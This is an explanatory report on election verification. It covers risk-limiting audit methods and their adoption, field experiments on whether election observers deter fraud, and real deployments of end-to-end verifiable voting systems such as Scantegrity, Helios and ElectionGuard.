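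Suppose officials report that Alice beat Bob by 55% to 45%, and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors start with the number 1. Each time they draw a ballot for Alice, they multiply their number by 1.1, which is her reported share divided by one half. Each time they draw a ballot for Bob, they multiply it by 0.9, which is his reported share divided by one half. They stop when the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit.

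If the first 32 ballots were all for Alice, the product would pass 20. In a more typical sample of 600 ballots, with 330 for Alice and 270 for Bob, the product is about 20.2. If those 600 ballots were split evenly, it would be about 0.05.

This limits the risk even if the election was really a tie. The next ballot is then equally likely to multiply the product by 1.1 or by 0.9, so on average the product stays the same. The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty, because otherwise she would come out ahead on average. If Bob really won, the odds are against her and her chance is even lower. If he had won by 55 to 45, the auditors would wrongly confirm Alice no more than about once in 8,000 audits.

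When the reported shares are right, the average number of ballots BRAVO needs is roughly 2 × ln(1/risk limit) / margin², where ln is the natural logarithm and the margin is a fraction. For Alice's ten-point margin, this is about 600 ballots. If she had won by 51 to 49, it would be about 15,000, because a margin one fifth as large needs 25 times as many ballots. The number varies by chance from audit to audit, so Ottoboni and colleagues suggest starting with a sample of two to four times the average, which gives about a 90% chance of finishing in one round.

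Most elections are not that close. Across 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008, Lindeman and colleagues calculated a median expected sample of 307 ballots. When a contest has more than two candidates, the auditors keep a separate product for the winner against each loser, and every product has to pass. They can also check several contests with the same sample.

BRAVO can fail to confirm a correct winner if the reported margin was much too large, because it tests whether the sample looks more like the reported shares or more like a tie. *CLIPAUDIT* (Rivest, 2017) gives the example of an election with 50,000 ballots where officials report a 70–30 split but the true split is 60–40. The reported winner is correct, but BRAVO will probably force a count of all 50,000 ballots. The paper's alternative method doesn't use the reported shares and stops once the winner's lead in the sample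 is about three times the square root of the number of ballots drawn. In an accurately reported 60–40 election with a 10% risk limit, it needs about 143 ballots on average, against 119 for BRAVO.

### Comparing ballots with the machine's records

Many newer scanners save a record of how they read each ballot. Auditors can draw a ballot at random, read it, and check whether the scanner read it the same way. Before they start, they have to check that all the records add up to the reported result.

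This ballot-comparison method needs far fewer ballots. A scanner that gives one of Bob's votes to Alice widens the gap between them by two votes, so it has to misread 5% of the ballots to turn a tie into a ten-point win for Alice. A random sample of 59 ballots has less than a 5% chance of missing every one of those errors. For a two-point margin, the scanner has to misread only 1%, and auditors need 299 ballots for the same assurance. The calculation is the same as for ballot challenges, except that auditors do the checking instead of vigilant voters.

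The actual rules require slightly larger samples, partly to allow for occasional honest mistakes, such as a scanner missing a faint mark. If the auditors find no discrepancy, they need to check about 2.2 × ln(1/risk limit) / margin ballots, where the margin is a share of all ballots cast. The factor of 2.2 varies slightly with how much error they allow for. Lindeman and Stark use about 2.1, which gives 4.8 / margin at a 10% risk limit.

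| Reported result | Ballot polling (average) | Ballot comparison (no discrepancies) |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 150 | 33 |
| 55–45 | 600 | 66 |
| 51–49 | 15,000 | 330 |
| 50.5–49.5 | 60,000 | 660 |

The figures above are all for a 5% risk limit. Discrepancies that favoured the winner make the sample larger. Under Lindeman and Stark's rule, with a 10% risk limit and a ten-point margin, each ballot on which the machine overstated the winner's lead by one vote adds 14 ballots to the sample. Each ballot that the machine gave to the winner instead of a loser adds 70, because a working scanner should almost never make that error.

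An audit of this kind took place in Merced, California, after the city's election in November 2011. The mayoral winner led by 194 votes, and the county's equipment couldn't report how it had read individual ballots. The county therefore made digital images of all 7,120 ballots, and a graduate student, Kai Wang, counted them with software he had written. His count gave the same winners. The auditors posted his reading of every ballot online before the audit began. This was in effect a commitment, because anyone could check that the readings didn't change later. The four people present each contributed two digits to the seed for choosing ballots at random, and the auditors compared 198 paper ballots with Wang's readings. All of them matched, which confirmed the mayor and the city council winners at a 10% risk limit. Ballot polling with BRAVO would have required checking about 3,700 ballots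 on average for the mayoral race, more than half of those cast.

Ballot secrecy makes comparison harder in polling places. Scanners there drop ballots into a bin in no fixed order so that nobody can match them to the sequence of voters. Auditors may therefore have to search through half a box to find the ballot that matches a particular record. Fuller and colleagues propose picking a random ballot first, then using the number the scanner printed on it to look up its record. But a compromised scanner could print the same number on several ballots, which would leave some records without a ballot and allow false votes to be hidden in them. The auditors therefore also have to check for repeated numbers.

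In batch comparison, auditors hand-count whole boxes of ballots and compare the totals with the machine's subtotals. This works with older equipment but takes a lot of work. Fuller and colleagues estimate that Connecticut would need a sample of more than 500,000 ballots for a one-point margin and a 5% risk limit.

### Why the size of the electorate hardly matters

Neither formula includes the number of voters. If 55% of ballots are for Alice, a ballot drawn at random has a 55% chance of being for her whether there are 100,000 ballots or ten million, so a random sample of 600 is about equally informative in both elections. California cast 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and Barack Obama won 61.1% of the vote there. Lindeman and Stark calculate that roughly 97 ballots could have confirmed his win at a 10% risk limit, with about 24 from Los Angeles County and perhaps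 one from the 14 smallest counties combined.

In simulations by Ottoboni and colleagues, the number of ballots auditors needed to sample barely depended on how many were cast. With a five-point margin and a 5% risk limit, auditors who wanted a 90% chance of finishing in one round needed to sample about 7,000 ballots, whether voters had cast 100,000, a million or ten million.

This means a statewide audit takes little work relative to the number of votes, while a close local one takes a lot. If 100,000 people vote and the margin is one percentage point, auditors need to examine about 62% of the ballots to have the same chance of finishing in one round. The preparation still depends on the number of ballots, because someone has to list them all before auditors can draw a sample.

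Auditing a fixed percentage can mean checking too few ballots or far more than necessary. California law has long required counties to hand-count the votes in 1% of precincts. Suppose a county has 200 precincts and software has altered the results in ten of them. Auditors who check two precincts at random will miss all ten about 90% of the time. In an election with ten million ballots, 1% is 100,000, when 150 would usually be enough for a 60–40 result. More importantly, a fixed-percentage audit normally doesn't require officials to keep counting until the evidence is strong enough. It can show that some machines worked properly, but it doesn't limit the chance of certifying the wrong winner.

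### The paper has to be right

A hand count can give the wrong result if someone has added, removed or altered ballots, so auditors need a compliance audit first. Lindeman and Stark want positive evidence that no such changes happened, without which a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". A written policy on storing ballots isn't enough, because auditors also need to know whether staff followed it. Some gaps are acceptable. For example, 500 missing ballots can't have changed the result if the winner led by 10,000 votes.

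Officials can reduce the problem by auditing sooner. Ottoboni and colleagues suggest that poll workers start the audit on election night, before the ballots leave the polling place, by giving each ballot the same small chance of selection. This version doesn't need a manifest. They calculate that sampling 1% of ballots would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the 2016 presidential result in 42 states, assuming the reported margins were right. Poll workers at a typical polling place would have examined about ten ballots. However, they would have to do this at the end of a long day, and no single observer could watch every polling place at once.

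Good storage doesn't help if the ballots were wrong when they were printed. Many US polling places use ballot-marking devices, which print a ballot from the voter's choices on a touchscreen. Andrew Appel, Richard DeMillo and Philip Stark argued in *Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Ensure the Will of the Voters* (2020) that audits of these ballots can't show who really won. If the machine prints Bob's name when the voter chose Alice, even a perfect hand count will count the vote for Bob. Voters can read the printout, but most don't check it carefully. If a machine altered 1% of ballots and one in ten of the affected voters noticed, only one voter in a thousand would complain. Officials couldn't tell whether the voter or the machine had made the mistake, as after a failed ballot challenge. Even if they believed the voter, they would have no correct ballots to count instead.

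I find no easy way around this argument. The audit can catch a scanner that miscounted the printed ballots, but it can't tell whether the printer recorded the voters' choices correctly. Ballots that voters mark by hand avoid the problem, although some voters with disabilities need a machine. In Georgia, the machines print a QR code, which the scanners count, next to text that the voter can read. Auditors who read the text can discover a code that doesn't match it, but not a machine that put the wrong name in both. A 2024 state law bans using QR codes for official counts after 1 July 2026, and that deadline forced a special legislative session in June 2026, according to the magazine Governing.

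### The ballots from Fulton County

On 28 January 2026, FBI agents with a search warrant took about 700 boxes of 2020 ballots and other election records from a warehouse in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta. The next day the FBI declined to say where the ballots were. The county's chairman, Robb Pitts, said of the records, "I don't know where they are. I don't know who has them" (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Georgia officials scramble for details of FBI raid of Fulton County*, 2026).

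Fulton County's custody of its ballots was in dispute well before the raid. According to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Fulton County Election raid* (2026), a state review board concluded in 2021 that the county's processes were sloppy and full of chain-of-custody problems, but it found no fraud that would have changed the outcome. The FBI's affidavit listed absentee ballots without the folds that an envelope should leave, missing scans of thousands of ballots, and apparent duplicates. County experts later told a court that many of these had innocent explanations, such as differently printed military ballots and scanning mistakes.

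But officials had finished Georgia's audit more than five years before the seizure, so the seizure doesn't show that bad custody ruined the audit. Joe Biden won all three statewide counts, including one done by hand. Niesse (2026), in *Skeptics of 2020 election look for answers from FBI raid in Fulton*, reports errors in the county and allegations that it counted nearly 4,000 votes twice in the machine recount, but no evidence that Donald Trump won the state.

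The harder problem is interpreting a new count of the ballots now. If it matched the old counts, it would be some further evidence for the result. If it didn't, people would have to work out whether the difference arose in 2020, in the county's warehouse or after the seizure, and they could do so only as far as the custody records allowed.

On 6 May a federal judge let the Justice Department keep the ballots, partly because the county had digital copies, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Judge rules Justice Department can keep seized Fulton County ballots* (2026). Copies may be enough for the county's legal purposes, but they can't replace paper in an audit, because the scans were already incomplete and anyone relying on them has to trust the equipment that made them. In November a judge ordered the county to give the copies to the State Election Board, according to PBS News' *Georgia's Fulton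 County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* (2026). Two days later, Raw Story's *Last-minute twist yanks FBI-seized ballots from Trump allies' grasp* (2026) reported that a judge had stopped the handover hours before it was due.

### From pilots in California to seven states

The first trials took place in California, where a 2010 law authorised pilots such as Merced's, which a federal grant paid for. Colorado authorised pilots in 2009 and held its first in Arapahoe County in 2013. It had planned to require risk-limiting audits from 2014, but ran the first statewide one in 2017. The 2017 audit covered one contest in each of 50 of the state's 64 counties, so most contests on the ballot went unchecked. Rhode Island passed a law in 2017 that required statewide audits from 2020.

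In 2018, the National Academies report *Securing the Vote* recommended that states require risk-limiting audits before they certify results, starting with pilots and reaching full use within a decade. The audits would cover all federal and state contests, and local ones where feasible. The report was more cautious about end-to-end verifiable voting, recommending that states and local governments pilot it in elections that also use paper ballots, and evaluate the pilots. It also advised against returning marked ballots over the internet.

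The largest test was in Georgia in November 2020, where Biden led by about 12,000 votes out of roughly five million, or about a quarter of a percentage point. At a 5% risk limit, BRAVO would have required checking about a million ballots on average. Ballot comparison would have required fewer than 3,000, but only if auditors could match individual ballots with the machine's records. Officials instead counted every ballot by hand, which is the simplest risk-limiting audit. The result stood, but the public argument about it continued.

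MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, which its staff updated in September 2026, gives the latest count of US states:

- Seven require risk-limiting audits.
- Six have run pilots.
- Three let state or local officials choose to conduct one.
- Thirty-six require traditional audits, usually of a fixed share of precincts, machines or ballots. Some of these states also appear in the groups above.

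Ballotpedia's *State of Election Administration Legislation 2023* (2023) reported that only three states required risk-limiting audits at the start of that year. The number has grown fairly quickly since then, but seven states is still far short of the National Academies' goal, with two years left. Other counts vary with the date and the definition. Governing counted six states that required regular audits in mid-2026, while Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits* lists 16 that "conduct" them, the same total as MIT's first three groups combined.

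Audits required by law may also cover few contests. Georgia's audit of its May 2026 primary covered all 159 counties but only two contests, and the state usually audits one. According to MIT Election Lab, Georgia's statutes don't specify what officials must do if they find discrepancies. An audit limits the risk of a wrong outcome only if officials have to continue until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted every ballot, so I would want to see a state's stopping rule before accepting that its audit is risk-limiting. Partisan reviews such as the one in Arizona in 2021 aren't risk-limiting audits, regardless of what their organisers called them.

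Outside the United States, risk-limiting audits are mostly still proposals, though there have been some tests, including one in Denmark. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) describes how officials could apply BRAVO in individual Indian constituencies. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) presents a method for checking whether a party or alliance really won a majority of seats, which lets auditors concentrate on the seats that matter most. The method doesn't work when parties negotiate a coalition only after the election, because nobody knows which majority to audit while the ballots are still available. IFES, an organisation that supports elections around the world, published a guide to using these audits internationally (IFES, *Risk-Limiting Audits*, 2021), and the Carter Center has produced one for election observers (Fryklund, *Risk-Limiting Audits*). Before a country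 can run these audits, it needs paper ballots and a reliable record of where the ballots have been.

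## What do election observers detect and deter?

Few places run risk-limiting audits, so outsiders check most elections by watching them. Party agents, domestic groups and international missions all do this. They see and want different things, but none of them can do much more than watch, object and report.

### Who the observers are

Party agents work for a party or a candidate, and the law usually allows them in the polling station. They have a strong motive to catch cheating by their rivals but little reason to report cheating by their own side. Some agents also cheat. In *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, Callen and Long (2015) studied 471 polling centres in Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. Local residents told the study's staff that candidates' agents had stolen or damaged election materials at 62 of the centres. Rival agents can watch each other, but in a party's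 stronghold its opponents may have nobody to send.

Domestic non-partisan observers come from civil society groups. For *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), Ichino and Schündeln worked with a Ghanaian coalition of 34 major organisations and many smaller ones. A coalition like this can cover far more of a country than foreign observers can. Its observers need accreditation from the electoral commission. In Ghana, they may talk to officials and party agents but may not help or interfere.

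International observer missions come only if the government invites them, which is also how outside evaluators usually get into AI companies. A mission's main power is to publish what it saw. Its members have no personal stake in who wins, but the organisations that send them may want good relations with the host. Missions are also expensive. The largest foreign mission in Afghanistan in 2010 had a budget of about $10 million and reached about 85 polling centres.

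### What a mission does

Europe's main observer body is the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), part of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Monitoring the Ballot* (2025) credits it with observing more than 400 elections in 57 countries over 30 years. ODIHR's *Election Observation Handbook* takes a mission through these stages:

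1. A small team visits beforehand to assess what kind of mission the election needs.
2. A core team of analysts reviews the election law and examines the campaign and the election administration.
3. Long-term observers work in the regions before election day, following the campaign and any complaints.
4. Short-term observers arrive for the last days of the campaign. On election day they visit polling stations and fill in standard forms, then watch the count and the adding up of results.
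5. The mission publishes a preliminary statement soon after the vote.
6. Some observers stay to follow complaints and the final results. ODIHR then publishes a final report with recommendations and follows up on them with the government.

Diplomats who visit polling stations on election day do useful work, but their visits don't amount to an election observation mission, according to the UK government's *International Election Observation and the Role of a Diplowatch*. Much of what can spoil an election happens weeks earlier, when officials decide who may stand, who may vote and who gets airtime.

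Missions also have a common set of rules, the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005). Under these rules, a mission needs guarantees of free movement and of access to every stage of the election, and it should not take money from the government it is observing. International IDEA, in *The Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation*, counts 55 endorsing organisations. The Declaration is voluntary, and governments can still invite groups that ignore it.

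### Parallel vote tabulation

Observers can check a national result without watching every count. In a parallel vote tabulation, an observer group sends observers to a random sample of polling stations. They watch the count and report the figures directly to the group, which uses them to estimate the national result. If the announced result differs from the estimate by more than sampling error, either somebody changed the totals after the local counts or the group made a mistake.

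The margin of error depends on how many stations are in the sample and how much results vary between stations. For a simple random sample of stations of similar size, it is about 1.96 × s / √n, where n is the number of stations and s is the standard deviation of a candidate's share across them. If s is 20 percentage points, a sample of 1,000 stations has a margin of about 1.2 points.

In Kenya's presidential election of August 2022, a domestic coalition called the Elections Observation Group sampled about 1,000 of the country's 46,229 polling stations and estimated that William Ruto had won 50.7% of the vote and Raila Odinga 48.7%, each with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The electoral commission announced 50.49% and 48.85%. The close match was good evidence that nobody had shifted the national totals by several points after the local counts. But Ruto's estimated lead was smaller than the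 margin of error, so the estimate couldn't show who had won, or whether Ruto had passed the 50% he needed to avoid a second round.

Roughly 300,000 people voted at the sampled stations, yet a random sample of about 2,200 individual ballots would have been just as precise. People who live near each other tend to vote alike, so each extra ballot from the same station adds little information. Ballot polling avoids this problem, but it needs access to the ballots, which officials rarely give observers.

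A parallel vote tabulation also takes the contents of each ballot box as given. If somebody stuffed the boxes in the morning, the estimate will include the false votes. To detect the stuffing, the organisers have to rely on what their observers saw during the day.

Callen and Long used a related method, which they call photo quick count. Many countries post a sheet with each polling station's results outside the door. In Afghanistan, the researchers' staff photographed these sheets the day after the vote, and the researchers later compared them with the figures officials published for the same stations. The two sets of figures should be identical, so the comparison has no sampling error at any one station, though it doesn't estimate the national result. The figures differed at 78% of the locations where both were available. Venezuela's opposition relied on the same kind of comparison in 2024,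 when it published tally sheets from polling stations.

### Does fraud fall, or does it move?

The number of incidents that observers report is a poor measure of what they achieve, because people who plan to cheat can avoid observers. Researchers get better evidence by randomly choosing which places to observe and comparing the results there with results elsewhere.

*Field experiment estimate of electoral fraud in Russian parliamentary elections* (Enikolopov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in Moscow in December 2011, in which a Russian group called Citizen Observer sent volunteers to 156 randomly chosen polling stations out of 3,164. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow*, the organisers kept the list secret from officials and observers until the last possible moment. The researchers estimated that United Russia,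 the ruling party, actually won about 36% of the city's vote, at least 11 points less than the official count. They consider 11 points a minimum because the observers probably didn't prevent all the fraud.

Any fraud that moved from observed stations to others would have exaggerated the gap, but not by much. Even if all of it had moved, spreading it over the other 3,008 stations would have added only about half a point to each. A bigger concern is that the result may not apply outside Moscow. In *Election observer effects*, Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (2016) found that 768 observers randomly assigned to polling stations in 21 Russian cities for the same election had only small effects on turnout and the ruling party's vote. Those stations may have had less election-day fraud, or the observers may have done less to stop it.

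In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, international observers visited polling stations chosen almost at random. Hyde (2007), in *The Observer Effect in International Politics*, compared those stations with the rest. According to the political science blog Good Authority, the incumbent's first-round vote share was about six points lower at the stations observers visited. He missed an outright win by 0.52 points. A six-point reduction across 9% of the vote would have been enough to cause that shortfall, so the observers may have forced the second round.

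However, a difference in votes doesn't have to come from fraud. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods*, by the Council of Europe's Venice Commission, says the observers' presence in Hyde's study could have affected the vote in some other way. Hyde's own experiment in Indonesia, *Experimenting in Democracy Promotion*, gives some support to this objection. Observers measurably affected the incumbent's vote in 2004, even though the election was widely regarded as democratic.

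Ichino and Schündeln studied voter registration before Ghana's 2008 election, and designed their experiment to detect whether fraud moved elsewhere when observers were present. The electoral commission had expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly two million. Parties drove supporters to registration centres in vans and buses, and someone who registered in several places could later vote in all of them.

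The researchers randomly chose 13 constituencies to receive observers and 26 to go without. Within the 13, they randomly assigned observers to about a quarter of the electoral areas. They then compared how much the number of registered voters had grown since 2004, which was about 26% on average. The table shows how the estimated increase in constituencies with observers differed from the increase in those without.

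| Electoral area | Difference in registration growth |
|---|---|
| Observed, no other observed area within 5 km | 7.6 points lower |
| Observed, one other observed area within 5 km | 5.9 points lower |
| Unobserved, no observed area within 5 km | 4.1 points lower |
| Unobserved, one observed area within 5 km | 1.4 points lower |

Observers reduced voter registration in the places they visited, but some of the people they deterred seem to have registered a few kilometres away. The reduction was less clear across whole constituencies, and a comparison that ignored neighbouring areas showed no clear effect. Overall, the researchers estimate that observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies.

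There is little evidence that officials became stricter because someone was watching. In a later survey, about 60% of officials in areas that observers had visited said staff asked for identification, compared with 56% elsewhere. Stricter officials also wouldn't explain why registrations rose nearby.

*Electoral fraud or violence*, a study of polling stations in Ghana's next election, in 2012, found that observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they monitored. Parties moved fraud to unobserved stations in areas that one party dominated, and moved violence to them in competitive areas. EGAP's *Brief 11*, a summary from a network of researchers, reports that relocation increased overvoting by only 13%, even in districts with many observers, and that fraud fell overall. In competitive districts, fraud also fell at stations without observers. Moving fraud may require a local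 organisation and an absence of opponents who would object, which would explain why it happened in strongholds.

In Afghanistan, Callen and Long tested whether the threat of observation reduces fraud. They randomly chose 238 of the 471 polling centres in their study and sent the managers letters announcing that someone would photograph the results. Candidates' agents stole or damaged materials at 8.1% of the centres that received a letter, compared with 18.9% of the others. The letters also cut the vote for the best-connected candidate in each province by about a quarter, from around 21 votes per polling station to around 15.

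The researchers' direct evidence on altered totals is weaker. They had photographs for only a small share of polling stations, partly because so many sheets were missing. They estimate that the letters prevented between 9 and 17 changed votes per station for each candidate with ties to the provincial official in charge of adding up results, but these estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

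Callen and Long found no sign that this fraud moved to nearby centres. The best-connected candidate got about seven fewer votes if another centre within a kilometre had received a letter, which suggests that managers warned one another. Callen and Long call this analysis speculative, because the experiment wasn't designed to test for effects on nearby centres. It also couldn't rule out that candidates switched to other methods. According to a Slate report quoted in The American Prospect, determined candidates found other ways to cheat.

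The Afghan experiment cost just over $100,000, or a little more than $200 per polling centre. The largest foreign mission's budget came to well over $100,000 per centre, although a mission also examines the law and the campaign, which observers cannot assess by photographing results sheets.

These experiments suggest that observers usually reduce election-day fraud in the places they cover, and that some of it moves when parties know where the observers are and have time to react. The experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary international missions. *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* cites comparisons across countries in which international observation tends to be associated with no improvement, or even with worse elections. That may partly be because missions go where they expect trouble. According to the same work, missions often don't choose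 polling stations at random, so their verdicts rest largely on unsystematic evidence. Missions could fix this with little extra effort by assigning observers at random, as the Ghanaian coalition did when it adjusted its plans for Ichino and Schündeln.

### Obstruction and disagreement

Observers can report that a government obstructed them, but not what it kept them from seeing. In Turkey's 2017 constitutional referendum, which the "Yes" side officially won by 51.4% to 48.6%, ODIHR reported that officials had impeded its observers during opening and voting, according to *Forensic analysis of Turkish elections in 2017–2018*.

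An observer organization can also stay away. Before Russia's parliamentary election in 2021, ODIHR wanted to send 500 observers. Russia limited it to 50, so ODIHR sent none. It avoided lending its name to an election it couldn't properly observe, but that left only observers whom the Russian government found more agreeable.

Observer missions that gain entry may contradict each other. In Zimbabwe in 2002, South Africa's official observers called the presidential election legitimate, while the Commonwealth's observers said that conditions had not allowed voters to express their will freely. ACE Project, an online library on running elections, links the drafting of the Declaration of Principles to observers' experience in Zimbabwe.

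The Declaration did not end such disputes. After Azerbaijan's presidential election in 2013, delegations from the European Parliament and the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, one of the Declaration's first endorsers, described election day as free, fair and transparent. ODIHR's observers, however, rated the count bad or very bad at 58% of the polling stations where they watched it. The missions' methods are a better guide to whom to believe than their conclusions. A figure from standard forms is more useful than a general impression from politicians on a short visit because it is easier to question.

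### Watching a voting machine

Observers cannot see a voting machine change a vote from Alice to Bob in its memory, no matter how many of them are watching.

ODIHR's current guidance on electronic voting, the *Handbook for the Observation of Information and Communication Technologies (ICT) in Elections* (2024), requires above all that people can meaningfully verify the votes, for example with a manual recount. ODIHR does not consider trust in officials, vendors, programmers or technicians alone an effective way to verify an election. A body independent of the election authority should be able to check all the votes, because voters' checks of their own ballots may not be enough to protect the overall result.

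By this standard, machines that keep only electronic records do badly. Experts can inspect the logs, but ODIHR warns that this may fail if the hardware breaks or someone manipulates the data. A paper record that voters can check is better if officials properly audit it. ODIHR says verification of internet voting is still a work in progress. Voters in Estonia and Switzerland can check what their encrypted votes contain, while voters in France can check only that the server received theirs.

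A mission can still learn a good deal about an electronic election. ODIHR assigns a technology analyst to ask who chose the system, who certified it, which documents are public and whether the losing parties trust it. ODIHR suggests sending experts early, because public tests or the ceremony at which trustees create the decryption key may take place before the main mission arrives. ElectionJudgments also recommends that observers evaluate testing, audits and certification, but notes that funding longer and more technical missions is a problem.

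However, ODIHR's observers may not certify that a system works, which is the national authorities' job. They also may not run unauthorised tests or handle equipment in ways that could look like tampering. These rules limit the proposal to have observers challenge ballots themselves when few voters do. A mission would need the host country's authorisation, and even then a failed challenge could put the observers in a dispute with the officials they are supposed to watch. Domestic observers and party agents would be better placed to make challenges where the law allows.

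Checking the bulletin board of an end-to-end verifiable election raises fewer of these problems. A mission could download the public record and run its own verification software without access to voting machines or polling stations. It would still need observers at polling stations to find out whether officials had turned voters away or let others vote twice.

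## Where has end-to-end verifiable voting been used?

Election observers have had few chances so far to check a public bulletin board. In *U.S. Election Expert Perspectives on End-to-end Verifiable Voting Systems*, published in February 2026, Haney, Dawkins and colleagues list the US elections in which people voting in person could use an end-to-end verifiable system. Most of the researchers work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which helps write the federal guidelines for voting equipment. They count four elections, all small: one each in Takoma Park and College Park in Maryland, Fulton in Wisconsin and Preston in Idaho. But Takoma Park used its system twice, in 2009 and 2011, so the total is five.

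End-to-end verifiable voting has been used more widely in internet elections. The table lists the main uses of both kinds, with a dash where there is no reliable figure.

| Election | System | Ballots | Did the verifiable count decide the result? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLouvain, Belgium, March 2009 | Helios | About 4,000 | Yes | Other universities and associations adopted Helios |
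| Takoma Park, November 2009 | Scantegrity II | 1,728 | Yes, with a full hand recount | The city used it again |
| IACR, from 2010 | Helios | – | Yes | One void election, in 2025 |
| Takoma Park, November 2011 | Scantegrity II | – | Yes | No known later use |
| Victoria, Australia, November 2014 | vVote | About 1,100 | Yes | No known later use |
| Fulton, February 2020 | ElectionGuard | A few hundred expected | No | A second pilot, in Idaho |
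| Preston, November 2022 | ElectionGuard | One precinct | No | A third pilot, in Maryland |
| College Park, November 2023 | ElectionGuard | – | Pilot | No known later US use |
| Basel-Stadt, Switzerland, March 2026 | Swiss Post | 2,048 | Officials could not decrypt it | The canton suspended its trial |
| Five other Swiss cantons, November 2026 | Swiss Post | At least 35,300 | Yes | Several cantons plan to expand |

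Estonia, whose internet voting is much larger, is harder to classify and comes later.

The most important number missing from the table is how many voters checked their ballots, because the protection depends on those checks. Researchers interviewed voters at the US polling places, but Haney and colleagues note that the interviews didn't cover what happened when people looked up their ballots at home. If one in twenty Takoma Park voters looked up their codes, a cheat who altered 50 of the 1,728 posted ballots would have about an 8% chance of escaping notice. That chance would be far higher if hardly anybody checked.

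### Takoma Park and Victoria

Takoma Park, a suburb of Washington, elected its mayor and council with Scantegrity II on 3 November 2009. Carback, Clark and Conway (2010) describe this as the first binding government election to use an end-to-end system with ballot privacy. Their early account gives 1,722 voters, and the later *Scantegrity II Municipal Election at Takoma Park* gives 1,728. The election was a demanding test for its size because voters in six wards ranked the candidates, could write in names and could vote early or by post, using ballots in two languages. The later paper reports "some glitches", but the system produced a result, and the election included a full hand recount of the paper ballots.

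Three independent auditors took part. Ben Adida, who created Helios, described his checks in Benlog's *Takoma Park* (2009). He regenerated the list of confirmation codes from the published data, so voters could compare their ballots with a list that didn't come from the city. He also examined the unused ballots. The Scantegrity team had to reveal every code on them and couldn't have known beforehand which ballots would be left over, so if their codes were correct, the codes on the used ballots probably were too. Adida found everything in order.

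Adida, an outsider, confirmed the count from published data without having to trust the people who ran the election. This was the kind of check the designers had promised. But Adida was also one of the few people in the world who already knew how to build such a system.

Before the second election, FairVote's *Internet Voting 2.0 and Other Advances in Election Technology in Takoma Park* described a plan to give absentee voters the same checks, so that they too could note their codes and look them up on election night.

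Victoria's vVote, used in the 2014 state election, was meant for people who found ordinary voting difficult, including blind voters and some Victorians abroad. Each voter got a printout of her preferences and a separate list showing the order of the candidates. She destroyed the candidate list before leaving, so the printout she kept let her check the bulletin board without revealing her vote. Unlike the paper ballots used in Takoma Park, this printout was a receipt.

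### STAR-Vote

STAR-Vote, the most ambitious US design, never reached a polling place. It began when Dana DeBeauvoir, the clerk of Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, asked a group of academics to help replace the county's paperless machines. The group included Josh Benaloh, who invented the ballot challenge, Philip Stark, who invented the risk-limiting audit, and Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University.

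A voter would make her choices on a touchscreen, which would store an encrypted copy and print a paper ballot and a receipt. Her vote would count once she put the paper ballot in the ballot box. She could instead challenge the ballot by taking it to a poll worker, and officials would later decrypt the electronic copy for her to check. The trustees would decrypt only the total of the votes cast. Auditors would then compare a random sample of the paper ballots with the electronic records.

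Each method would have made up for a weakness in the other. The audit would still have worked if few voters checked their receipts, and the proofs would have exposed some kinds of tampering even if officials had handled the paper badly. If the two had disagreed, officials would have known that something was wrong, though not always which record to believe.

The county asked companies for proposals in 2016, but none offered the complete system. It abandoned the plan in 2017 and later bought commercial machines that produce paper ballots. An enthusiastic county clerk and a design by leading experts weren't enough to turn STAR-Vote into a product, so we don't know how voters or poll workers would have coped with it.

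### ElectionGuard

In May 2019, Microsoft announced ElectionGuard, free software that manufacturers could add to voting machines they already sold. It released the code that September and offered rewards of up to $15,000 to people who reported security flaws.

The first trial of ElectionGuard was on 18 February 2020 in the town of Fulton, Wisconsin, during a primary for the state's supreme court. The day before, Microsoft said it expected a few hundred votes. Voters made their choices on a touchscreen, printed a paper ballot, received a tracking code and put the paper in a ballot box. Officials counted the paper ballots as usual, while ElectionGuard produced a second total. The town also kept its certified machines from previous elections ready in case the new ones failed.

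A bigger opportunity came in 2021, when Hart InterCivic, one of the three companies that dominate the US market, agreed to test ElectionGuard in its Verity voting system. More than 500 jurisdictions in 17 states used Verity. However, CyberScoop's *First major voting vendor, Hart InterCivic, partners with Microsoft on ambitious software* reported that Hart was the smallest of the three and was still looking for a county willing to run the trial.

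The trial took place on 8 November 2022, in a single precinct in Preston, Franklin County, Idaho. According to Hart InterCivic, voters filled in ordinary paper ballots and fed them into a scanner, which gave them a confirmation code. The county clerk announced the result from Hart's usual count. Voters could later look up their codes on a separate website, and anyone could run a verifier on the encrypted results. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, wrote its own verifier and used it to check the election.

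Hart's account of the procedure doesn't include a ballot challenge, so voters apparently couldn't test whether the scanner had encrypted their marks correctly. This did little harm in Idaho, because the paper ballots decided the result.

In July 2023, Microsoft handed ElectionGuard over to the new Election Technology Initiative, run by the Council of State Governments, an association of state officials, and The Turnout, a group that works with election offices. Microsoft promised to keep contributing money and expertise. It also said the pilots had proven that the technology worked and that "the theory holds up". But the pilots covered only one town and one precinct, in elections that ElectionGuard didn't decide, so they are limited evidence for that claim. The initiative ran its first pilot in College Park that November.

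Haney and colleagues list no US election that used ElectionGuard after College Park's. Hart has since released a newer system, Verity Vanguard, the first certified under version 2.0 of the federal guidelines. Six states have approved it, but Hart's summaries of its announcements don't mention ElectionGuard. More than seven years after Microsoft launched ElectionGuard, it has a published design, free code and several independent verifiers, but no US election office is known to use it regularly.

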